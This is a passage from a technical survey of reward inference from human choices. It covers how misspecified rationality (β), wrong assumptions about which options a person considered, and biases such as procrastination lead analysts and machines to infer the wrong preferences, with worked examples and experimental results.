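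A wrong β stops being harmless when the machine weighs the inferred rewards against something of known value. For example, a commuter who prefers the train to the bus by 1 unit and has a β of 1 takes the train on 73% of mornings. An analyst who assumes β = 0.5 will infer a preference of 2 units, and a machine using that figure would pay a fare worth 1.5 units, leaving the commuter 0.5 worse off than on the bus. An analyst who assumes β = 2 will infer a preference of 0.5. The machine would then not pay a fare worth 0.75, and the commuter would miss a gain of 0.25.

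A wrong β matters too when data are scarce, because β determines how much each choice should shift the analyst's initial beliefs. It also matters when the analyst combines evidence from different people or different kinds of feedback, since no single rescaling of the rewards can correct several different errors in β.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured the damage in simulations with little data. The setting was a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A simulated person's reward function gave each colour a value, and a learner tried to infer the four values from one of three kinds of feedback:

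- In a demonstration, the person steers a route through the grid.
- In a comparison, the person picks the better of two routes.
- In an emergency stop, the person sees the robot's planned route and picks the point at which to halt it.

The learner considered 1,000 candidate reward functions, each scaled so that the squares of its four values summed to 1. This prevented the learner from compensating for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards. It received five pieces of feedback and then optimised its posterior mean reward. Ghosal and colleagues scaled regret so that 0 meant doing as well as a machine that knew the true rewards, and 1 meant doing no better than random behaviour.

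The default learner always used β = 1, a second was given the true value, and a third estimated β beforehand from 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions. The third learner's estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average, and it did about as well as the learner given the true β.

The default learner had much higher regret when it overestimated β, meaning the simulated people were noisier than it assumed. When it underestimated β, its regret was about as low as the others', although its estimates of the four values were less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side.

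### Why overestimating β is riskier

Suppose someone takes flat B when flat C, which is 3 units better, was available. Under the true utilities, the softmax rule gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−3β), which is 0.74 if β is 0.1, 0.05 if β is 1, and 0.0001 if β is 3. An analyst who assumes β = 0.1 will therefore hardly change their mind after one such choice, while an analyst who assumes β = 3 will almost discard the true utilities. Under β = 3, if a rival set of utilities puts B far ahead of the other flats, its odds relative to the true set could rise by a factor of about 8,000.

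To be safe, the low setting should also do little harm when the person chooses well. Ghosal and colleagues' first proposition is that if the person always chooses the best option, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof maximises exp(β · r(c)) for the chosen option but omits the sum in the denominator, and the proposition is false when that sum is included.

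Two options are enough to show this. If their true rewards are 1 and 0 and β = 1, the probability of choosing the better one is 0.73. Rewards of 2 and 0 raise it to 0.88, so they fit a correct choice better than the true rewards do. The proposition still fails if the scale is fixed, as in the grid experiments. Rewards of 0.71 and −0.71 have squares that sum to 1, just as 1 and 0 do, but they give the correct choice a probability of 0.80.

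Both reward functions prefer the same option in that example, but in others the better-fitting one leads to a bad decision. Suppose a tenant values a unit of quiet at 1 and a unit of space at 0, and chooses a flat that is one unit quieter and one unit larger than the alternative. Weights of 0.71 on both features fit this choice better than the true weights do. If a machine using the better-fitting weights then had to choose between another half unit of quiet and another unit of space, it would pick the space, leaving the tenant 0.5 worse off than if it had picked the quiet.

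A correct choice can still mislead the analyst, but only by a limited amount. If the person chose the best of n options, no term in the denominator is larger than the numerator, so the choice has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward function, whatever β the analyst assumes. No rival reward function can give it a probability above 1, so one correct choice among four flats can move the odds against the truth by a factor of four at most. These factors can build up over many choices, but the damage from even one mistake has no upper bound, because it grows exponentially with the assumed β.

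Ghosal and colleagues add that the learner becomes more confident as β increases, which is dangerous when the evidence contains mistakes. Their proof compares β = 0 with infinite β, and confidence need not rise steadily in between. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible, one giving the options rewards of 1 and 0 and the other 10 and 0, and the person picks the better option. The learner still considers the two functions equally likely at both extremes of β, but at β = 0.3 it gives the second a probability of 62%. The warning about mistakes still holds, because as β grows the learner rules out every reward function under which the chosen option was not the best.

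Assuming a low β also has a drawback, because the learner gives good evidence too little weight. In the commuter example, the reward function is either "quiet" (train 2, bus 1) or "cheap" (train 1, bus 2). Suppose there is also a coach that is equally good under both. After seeing one journey, an analyst who assumes β = 0.5 is unsure which reward function is right and books the coach. An analyst who assumes β = 3 books whatever the commuter took. The table gives the average regret.

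| Value of the coach | Commuter's true β | Analyst assumes β = 0.5 | Analyst assumes β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 1.9 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1.7 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

If the coach is worth 1.9, overestimating β adds 0.28 to the average regret and underestimating it adds 0.05. If the coach is worth 1.7, overestimating adds 0.08 and underestimating adds 0.25. In the worst case the low β is safer at both values, because it never loses more than 0.3, while the high β loses a full unit whenever the commuter's one recorded journey was a mistake. How much a low β adds to the average regret depends on whether a good compromise is available. The grid experiments support erring low to reduce average regret too, but only in environments like those grids.

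### Using β to absorb a bias

People also depart from maximising in systematic ways, so Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with an "extremal" bias judged a route by its most intense moments instead of its total reward. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists the chance of bad ones.

All of these simulated people chose by softmax with β = 1, applied to values that the bias had distorted. The default learner correctly assumed β = 1, but the learner that estimated β had lower regret when people showed myopia or the extremal bias in their demonstrations. Its estimate reflected the bias as well as the randomness, so it treated biased choices as weaker evidence and reduced the harm they did. For myopic demonstrations, lowering the default to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to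 the others, and raising it to 5 left it further behind. When people had both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the estimated β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases, with standard errors of about 0.1.

Estimating β did not help with optimism, and it helped only slightly with emergency stops by myopic people. To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues calculated how closely softmax choice could imitate each biased person under many reward functions, assuming unlimited data. Every reward function fitted badly for extreme optimists and pessimists, and every one fitted well for severely myopic people. In both cases the true reward function fitted no better than the others, so no value of β could have revealed it. A β estimated from an optimist pursuing one reward function also transferred poorly to another reward function, much as the β that matches the tenant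 changes with the flats on offer.

With severe myopia, by contrast, the estimated β barely changed across reward functions, but the learner still did worse than one that accounted for the bias.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real users, aged 21 to 58. They told each user what every colour was worth, so that the researchers knew the true reward function, and collected five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. To make the demonstrations hard, they had the grid advance six steps a second and the marker keep sliding if the user pressed nothing. For each reward function, the learner estimated β from the user's feedback on the other four.

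This estimate gave better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02). Comparisons showed no significant difference (p = 0.34), because the users answered almost perfectly and left little noise to model. The clearest gain came when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). But the 35 trials came from only seven people, who were pursuing rewards the researchers had assigned.

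The value of β matters more when the learner picks the questions, because it affects both what the learner asks and how it interprets the answer. A demonstration is a choice among a vast number of routes, so a reliable person's demonstration is very informative. A noisy person will probably pick one of the many routes that reveal little, so it is better to ask them to compare two well-chosen routes. In one simulation, people were very noisy in demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable in comparisons (β = 10). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both asked for the wrong kind of feedback, and correcting the β it used to select questions helped a great deal. In another simulation, the learner assumed β = 10 by default, which was far too high for every kind of feedback. There, the β it used to interpret answers mattered more than the β it used to select questions.

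### Estimating β for each person or task

The calibration in these experiments works only if the researchers know which reward function a person is pursuing. Usually the learner must estimate both β and the rewards, but choices alone determine only their product, so separating them requires some outside measure. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses money. It first estimates β times a person's costs from their choices, then isolates β by asking them to choose between options that carry different known payments. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, in a related model where the noise follows a bell curve, comparisons cannot determine both the scale of the rewards and the amount of noise. The learner can recover both if it also knows how likely each option's utility is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds.

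When many people judge the same options, their answers can at least show which people are more reliable than others. Shejole and colleagues estimate a separate β for each worker, from 1 for a good worker, through 0 for one who answers at random, to −1 for one who deliberately answers wrongly. They fix the scale of the rewards by convention. On about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older, by 4,091 workers, their method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for a model with the same β for everyone. The gain may be small because the creators of the dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the single-β model deteriorated sharply and theirs deteriorated much less.

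Even the direction of the rewards depends on an assumption about whether most workers answer honestly or backwards. The comparisons cannot show which is true, because the predicted answers stay the same if every reward and every worker's β changes sign.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict β from people's characteristics instead. They used 42,306 comparisons of chatbot answers from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. β was about 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and about 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models than for the baseline familiarity group. Fluent English made almost no difference (0.009). To separate β from the rewards, they had to fix the effect of one characteristic in advance.

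These differences may reflect people's tastes rather than their reliability. The model has one reward function for everybody, so a participant with consistent but unusual tastes will often disagree with it and receive a low β. A learner that then gives this person's answers less weight is discounting their values. *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling people's answers produces a reward model for an average rater who may not match any actual person. It proposes adjusting the model for each rater, with the adjustments pulled towards the group's values to limit the error in individual estimates.

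One β per person may still be too few. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the same person may judge some kinds of question reliably and others badly. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set β separately for each comparison. They built a training set from questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one, and made the simulated human prefer the biased answer three times out of four. A language model judge estimated how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and they set β lower for preferences more likely to be biased. They then trained another language model on the resulting rewards and counted how often it gave the correct answer.

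That model was correct 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. With every fixed β that Horter and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 1, it was correct only about 2% of the time. A low β did not help because it doesn't change which answer is rated higher. If people prefer the biased answer three times in four, softmax inference rates it higher by log(3)/β. Lowering β widens that gap but never changes its sign, so with enough data the system will learn the bias however little weight it gives each answer.

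Setting β for each comparison worked because the judge supplied information that the preferences did not contain. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model's share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, little better than guessing, the difference was at most one point.

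## Options the person never considered

An analyst with the right β will still draw the wrong lesson from a choice if they are wrong about the choice set. The sum in the softmax formula runs over every option the analyst assumes the person had, so choosing one option counts as evidence against all the others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, which has flashy packaging and fewer peanuts, because they didn't notice the other. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. An analyst makes the same mistake by assuming that a satisficer who stopped early compared every option.

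The mistake is especially easy to make with demonstrations because nobody gives the demonstrator a list of options. Jeon and colleagues follow the usual practice of treating a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories (paths of movement), including ones the person could not have produced.

### How a choice can count against the truth

Suppose four flats differ only in quietness, scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. A tenant who values each point of quiet at 1 unit hears about only the two noisiest flats and takes the one that scores 1. An analyst assumes softmax choice with β = 1 and starts with two equally likely reward functions: "quiet", in which each point is worth 1, and "lively", in which each point is worth −1.

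| Flats the analyst thinks the tenant considered | Average score | Probability of "quiet" after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.12 |

Because the scores in each set are evenly spaced, the result follows a simple rule:

log odds of "quiet" over "lively" = 2β × (score of the chosen flat − average score of the assumed set)

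The analyst in effect checks whether the chosen flat is quieter than the average flat on the assumed list. A similar comparison applies whenever the reward function is a weighted sum of features. If the weights start at zero, the fit improves fastest when they move in the direction of the chosen option's features minus the average features of the options on the assumed list.

The last row of the table is the worst case, because the analyst has added two flats the tenant never heard of and left out the one they turned down. The tenant therefore appears to have picked the noisiest flat available. Three such choices would put the odds at about 400 to 1 in favour of "lively". A machine choosing among all four flats would then take the one that scores 0, with a regret of 3, the largest possible. The second row leads to the same bad decision, but with less confidence, because the assumed set still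 contains one flat that is noisier than the tenant's.

### Which errors did harm in the experiments

Freedman, Shah and Dragan sort these errors by how the assumed set relates to the real one and by whether the person could choose the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the person picks something outside the assumed set, because the robot would then detect its mistake and could fall back on safe behaviour.

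Freedman and colleagues tested each kind of error in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. A route earned reward for reaching a goal, and gained or lost reward for crossing lava and for each step taken. The robot was given the value of the goal but not the other two values. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their real choice set, and the robot interpreted it as a softmax choice from a different set. Both sets were selected at random from the routes that are optimal under some candidate reward function. Regret was measured against a robot given the real choice set, so negative regret means that the wrong assumption happened to help.

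| Assumed choice set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Overlapping | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

(The sixth combination cannot occur. If the assumed set is too small, every option in it is also open to the person.)

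When the person could choose the best option, the errors roughly cancelled out, and a theorem explains why. Suppose a person would make the same choice from set X as from set Y. If they had X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is the return from reasoning with X minus the return from reasoning with Y. If they had Y and the robot assumes X, the regret is the same number with the opposite sign, so the average is zero if the two situations are equally likely. But designers' errors are rarely so balanced. A robot that always assumes people could have done anything will always err in the same direction. Individual regrets also varied widely, reaching 1.17 among the overlapping sets whose mean was almost exactly zero.

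The condition behind the theorem fails when the best option was unavailable to the person. If the assumed set contains all the person's real options, it must at least contain something worse than what they chose (provided they had a choice at all), but a set that only partly overlaps them may not. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the person has two poor routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contains only shorter routes with less lava, so it concludes that the person wants long routes and lava. One case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half the total in the table's last row, so the mean of 2.06 is a poor guide to the typical case.

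A fifth grid used a more realistic error. The simulated person assumed that a route had to end at the goal, and so never considered one that avoided the lava altogether. The robot inferred that they had rejected that route, and its regret was 0.67. It was also less confident than a robot with the correct choice set would have been, so low confidence did not prevent it from acting badly.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt, partly because sets that were too large sometimes helped. But that benefit was only 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily be noise. Their better reason is that adding options makes the disastrous kind of overlap less likely. Even so, when the best option was not available to the person, sets that were too large had a mean regret of 0.23, compared with 0.04 for sets that were too small.

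### Assuming fewer options on purpose

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite policy. Their example is a person with a disability who steers a robot arm with a joystick and wants it to carry coffee upright. Even at their best, the person spills some of it. If the robot assumes the person could have kept the cup level, it will learn to spill coffee.

The argument assumes that the person is a perfect maximiser. The best option in a set is also the best in any smaller set that contains it. So if the robot's assumed set leaves out some options the person considered but adds none, the robot never rules out the true reward function. At worst, the assumed set contains only the demonstration, and the robot learns nothing. If the assumed set includes options the person never considered, one of them may be better than the demonstration, and the robot may then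 rule out the true reward function and become certain of a false one.

Jonnavittula and Losey also conclude that a robot that assumes too small a choice set will be too cautious. That need not hold under softmax choice. Suppose a tenant considers flats scoring 0, 2 and 3 for quietness and takes the quietest. With β = 1, the odds that the tenant prefers quiet are 17 to 1. If the analyst overlooks the flat that scores 2, the odds rise to 20 to 1, because the choice looks more decisive without the closest alternative. In Freedman and colleagues' grids, robots that assumed too small a choice set were more confident on average than robots with the correct one.

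The robot still has to decide which options to include. People who are teaching try to avoid poorer options, so the robot can't rely on them to reveal those options. If a user has two possible trajectories whose rewards differ by 1 and chooses by softmax with β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is only 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from each demonstration: noisier versions, versions that need fewer joystick commands, and versions in which the commands change less. If all of these spill more coffee than the person did, the robot infers that the person was trying not to spill.

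Ten students tested the method by using a two-axis joystick to control a real robot arm with seven joints. In one task, moving the arm also tilted the cup; in another, the robot's motion was noisy; in the third, users could not rotate the gripper around an obstacle. A robot programmed to assume that users could demonstrate anything reproduced their flawed demonstrations. The new method recovered the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret, and users rated it higher (p < 0.01). But the experimenters made the desired behaviour impossible to demonstrate in every task, so the study could not show how much worse the method performs when people can demonstrate what they want.

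### When the person could have done better

Suppose a cup can be carried at a tilt of 0, 20, 40 or 60 degrees, and a user demonstrates 20 degrees five times. The robot considers two reward functions. "Upright" loses 1 unit for every 20 degrees of tilt, and "tilted" loses 1 unit for every 20 degrees away from a 20-degree tilt (perhaps the user drinks through a straw). With β = 1, a robot that assumes all four tilts were possible favours "tilted" by 58 to 1. This is correct if the user is skilled and wanted the tilt, but badly wrong if the user is unskilled and could not hold the cup any straighter.

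A robot that starts at even odds and assumes 20 degrees was the least tilt the user could manage stays at even odds in both cases, however many demonstrations it sees. It will act on whatever it believed beforehand, so if it leaned towards "upright", the skilled user will lose 1 unit on every trip and can't correct this by demonstrating again. The result is worse if the robot considers only "less tilt is better" and "more tilt is better", because each demonstration will then make it more confident that the skilled user wants the cup upright.

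Assuming the person considered fewer options, like assuming a low β, protects against confident errors by discarding evidence. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) makes this trade-off adjustable in a related method that copies behaviour instead of inferring rewards. The robot considers actions within a chosen distance of those the person showed and looks for a simple pattern among them. A larger distance gives simpler behaviour that may depart further from the demonstrations, so Sagheb and Losey recommend a large distance for novices and a small one for experts.

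Econometrics offers some support for assuming fewer options. In *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain that under softmax choice, adding options a person never had biases the estimates, while leaving out real options need not, because the relative odds of any two options do not depend on the rest of the set. They simulated 1,000 people who chose ten times from up to five options, with a true preference weight of 2. When 30% of the people were missing one option at random and the analyst assumed they had all five, the estimate fell to 1.48. When those people had only two options, it fell to 0.86. Options missing at random made the preference look weaker, whereas in the example of the four flats, the quiet ones were missing systematically, which made the preference look reversed.

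Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) acknowledge in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* that the result depends on how the analyst selects the smaller set. The analyst must be equally likely to select the same set whichever of its members the person chose. Suppose someone picks flats at random, and the analyst always assumes that they could have had only that flat or noisier ones. The chosen flat will always be the quietest in the assumed set, so the analyst will infer a strong taste for quiet that doesn't exist. Jonnavittula and Losey's alternatives are open to a similar objection, because the robot builds them from the demonstration and would have built different ones from a different demonstration.

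The rule "assume fewer options" is therefore sound only if the person really had the options that remain, the analyst did not pick them to make the choice look good, and the machine has something harmless to do while it is unsure. A badly chosen short list can be worse than a long one, as the example of the flats scoring 1, 2 and 3 shows.

A more cautious approach is to assume only a minimum number of options that the person considered. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) show that if someone considered at least κ of n options and took the best they saw, their choice must be among the n − κ + 1 best overall. A tenant who considered at least two of four flats can't have taken the worst one. This usually leaves a range of possible preferences, and it gives wrong results if κ is too high. When they applied the method to car insurance, they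 found that low levels of risk aversion could explain the excesses (deductibles) that households chose, whereas some earlier studies had reported levels that seemed implausibly high. Their explanation requires more than three in four households to have overlooked some of the options.

### Finding out what the person considered

Choices alone often don't show whether someone rejected an option or never considered it. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove this for a broad class of preferences. For anyone who overlooks some options, there is an imaginary person who considers everything, dislikes those options enough never to pick them, and makes the same choices. Both would need the same compensation for a price rise, so an economist assessing a tax doesn't need to know whether people overlooked an option or disliked it, as long as the tax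 doesn't change what they consider. If it does, people may stop considering something they value highly, and their purchases may not show how much they have lost. A shopping robot that compares every pack of peanuts also changes which options are considered, so it needs to know whether the shopper rejected the cheap pack or missed it.

Recommender systems face the same problem, called exposure bias. A user who sees ten films gives no evidence about the films that never appeared, as *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) notes. Some systems can record which options they showed, and *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) cites evidence that modelling choice among the displayed options reduces this bias. But such a record does not establish which options the user noticed.

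Another approach is to infer what people overlooked. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to ignore ice, traffic cones or parked cars to different degrees, and estimated these tendencies from their routes. The method recovered a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the simulated drivers usually paid attention to parked cars anyway. The method also assumes the reward function is known, whereas reward inference has to find it.

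For some tasks, a robot doesn't need to know which options the person considered. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, assume that a person with a clumsy joystick still reaches the right goal. Their robot learns how close each situation is to the goal, ignores the person's particular movements and looks for faster routes. In a pick-and-place task, a real robot arm using this method finished in 12 seconds, while one that copied the demonstrations took 100. The method suits tasks where only the end result matters, unlike carrying coffee, where what happens along the way matters too.

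A robot can also ask about features that the first demonstrations left unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies these features and asks the user for new demonstrations that take them into account. It then uses a separate β for each feature, set high for the features it asked about and low for the rest. A careless tilt in the first demonstrations therefore need not count as a preference, but a tilt that the user repeats after being asked about it is strong evidence of one.

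## The procrastinator: adding a bias to the model, or trying to learn it

Some people know all their options and still keep choosing one they will regret. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one day and is tedious, which lowers her utility by 1, and the finished paper brings her a reward of R the day after. Each day of delay reduces the reward slightly, only enough to break ties. Alice puts the paper off for eight days and writes it on the ninth. An analyst wants to infer R from her behaviour.

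A strict maximiser would never behave like this. She would write the paper on the first day if R were above 1, because waiting gains her nothing, and would never write it if R were below 1.

Softmax choice allows for the delay, but it leads the analyst to conclude wrongly that Alice doesn't care about the paper. Suppose the analyst assumes β = 4 and considers two values of R equally likely: 2.6 if she cares about the paper, and 0.5 if it isn't worth the effort. If she cares, waiting one more day barely lowers her reward as long as she writes the paper later, so the softmax rule gives a probability of about 0.5 that she waits. If she doesn't care, waiting is better by 0.5 and the probability is 0.88. Each day of waiting multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by 1.76, so after six days they are about 30 to 1.

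When Alice writes the paper on the last day, the odds that she doesn't care fall only from 93:1 to 11:1. The analyst's average estimate of R is then 0.67, which is too low to justify the work. A machine using that estimate would cancel her next paper, with a regret of 1.6. A longer deadline makes the error worse. If Alice had twenty days and again finished on the last, the odds that she doesn't care would be over 5,000:1. A larger β would help a little. With nine days and β = 10, the analyst would be 98% sure after six days that Alice doesn't care and 62% sure after she finished, which is close to their initial belief.

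### Adding procrastination to the model

Hyperbolic discounting is a standard model of this behaviour. An outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how steeply the person discounts the future. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates it with someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, while $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. Someone who discounted value by the same proportion for each day of delay would never reverse a choice this way.

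Suppose Alice discounts hyperbolically and each day compares writing the paper today with writing it tomorrow:

value of writing today = R / (1 + k) − 1

value of writing tomorrow = R / (1 + 2k) − 1 / (1 + k)

Tomorrow wins whenever R is less than 1 + 2k. On the ninth day there is no tomorrow, and she writes the paper if R is more than 1 + k. She therefore leaves it until the last day exactly when

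1 + k < R < 1 + 2k

With R = 2.6 and k = 1, writing today is worth 0.30 and writing tomorrow 0.37. The comparison is the same every morning, so she always plans to start the next day.

The table compares the softmax analyst with one who also allows for discounting. The second analyst considers it equally likely that Alice chooses by softmax with β = 4 or that she discounts with k = 1 and makes no random slips.

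| What the analyst has seen | Probability that Alice cares: softmax only | Probability that Alice cares: softmax or discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Six days of waiting | 3% | 41% |
| Eight days of waiting | 1% | 42% |
| Paper written on day nine | 8% | 96% |

The broader analyst never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care, because a discounter would wait whether she cared or not. When Alice writes the paper on the last day, the analyst learns a lot, because a discounter with R = 0.5 would not have written it at all.

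This analyst knew k, and a real one would have to estimate it. Someone with R = 4 and k = 2 would behave exactly as Alice does. Suppose Alice then falls ill and can't write a second paper of the same value, but a machine could pay a fee worth 3 units to have it written for her. It should pay if R is 4 but not if R is 2.6, and her record fits both. (Later theorems deal with how much harm a wrong discount rate can do.)

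Adding a bias to the model can also introduce an error, because the analyst may choose the wrong bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, describe a student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An analyst who explains the delay by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

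### A wrong theory that predicts well

Checking each theory's predictions may not catch such mistakes. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A theory that identifies the goal can do better only if it is also nearly right about how the daily work leads to that goal.

Scoring the theories by likelihood does not remove the problem. If the enjoyment theory assigns 99% probability to a boring task each day, its log-likelihood over the hundred days is 99 · log(0.99) + log(0.01), or −5.6. To match that, the goal theory must assign an average probability of about 94.6% to what the person does each day. An analyst who understands the person's aim but can't predict their daily routine that well will therefore prefer the wrong theory.

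More detailed records might help, since someone studying for an exam chooses different books from someone reading for fun. But they help the goal theory only if it predicts the added details well. Sentences have grammar, yet for years language models that used only the last few words predicted the next word better than models that parsed the sentence.

The theory that the person enjoys the work fails when conditions change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the person will take it, but a machine using this theory will keep finding them more work. A change of conditions does not expose some other errors. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. If that person would go on smoking in almost any circumstances, the theory that they value smoking will keep predicting their behaviour correctly.

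### Inferring beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues avoid settling on one explanation in advance by jointly inferring a person's utilities and beliefs, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they foresee their own temptations. A discounter who wrongly assumes that their future self will keep to today's plan is called naive, and one who correctly predicts the change is called sophisticated.

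Alice was naive. A sophisticated Alice with the same R and k would finish on day 3. She would know that if she put the paper off that day, she would not write it until day 6, and waiting three days is worth less to her than starting at once (0.27 against 0.30).

Evans and colleagues used a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one example, a simulated person sets off on the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This is odd whichever place they prefer, because someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. The two main explanations in the researchers' program are that the person chooses very noisily or that they are a naive discounter. A naive discounter must value the café more than the doughnut, or they would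 not have set off towards it, but not so much more that they could resist the doughnut when they passed the shop.

A person who takes a long detour to the café may be a sophisticated discounter avoiding the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop is closed, they may instead have been heading there, unaware that it was closed. The program gives each explanation a probability.

The model can infer that a person prefers the option they chose less often. In one test, the simulated person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without time-inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

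Evans and colleagues checked whether these inferences were sensible by asking people to judge the same behaviour. The 120 people who knew that the diner had accurate information, and had already seen the diner go to the café twice, rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background, and they more often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for one doughnut shop over the other. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

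In the test with three meals, 54% of 50 judges thought the diner preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that many people don't simply infer that someone prefers what they choose most often. But the judges' agreement with the model doesn't show that the model is correct, since they may share its assumptions, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

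More recent work models the mental process behind the bias. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people who act sensibly on beliefs that their memory has distorted. Each simulated person had to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At every step, each stored sighting had a fixed chance of being forgotten. With perfect memory, they looked once and walked straight to the goal. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they looked several times, and with a 70% chance, they went back to check. With no memory, they guessed without looking.

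An observer that saw only the person's surroundings and actions could estimate this forgetting rate. On average, the error in its estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps and ended below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use the estimates. It mostly left alone people with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told people with almost no memory where to go.

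The results come only from simulation, and the observer knew the layout of the maze, the form of the memory failure and the person's goal. Knowing the goal matters for reward inference, because an observer who didn't know it could conclude that the person kept going back to the first room because they liked it.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the general problem across economics and machine learning. By their count, if a person has two possible actions in each of ten situations, ten probabilities fully describe their behaviour, but it takes 211 numbers to describe the rewards, beliefs and discount rate behind it. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions, which removes most of the unknowns but rules out cases like the closed noodle shop. Rawat and Rust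 find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether a satisficer falls short because they can't optimise or because they hold mistaken beliefs.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

All of these methods use data to choose among biases that a researcher has listed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an analyst without such a list cannot learn the bias from behaviour alone, even if they know what the person would do in every possible situation.

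They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases. At least three explanations fit a commuter who always takes the train on dry days and the bus on wet days.

| Explanation | Reward for the usual choice | Reward for the other choice | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest reward |
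| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Take the train if dry and the bus if wet, whatever the rewards |

All three explanations predict the same choice in every kind of weather, so no further observation of the commuter can show which is correct. But on a dry day, a machine should book the train if the commuter is rational, the bus if the commuter is anti-rational, and either one if the commuter has no preferences.

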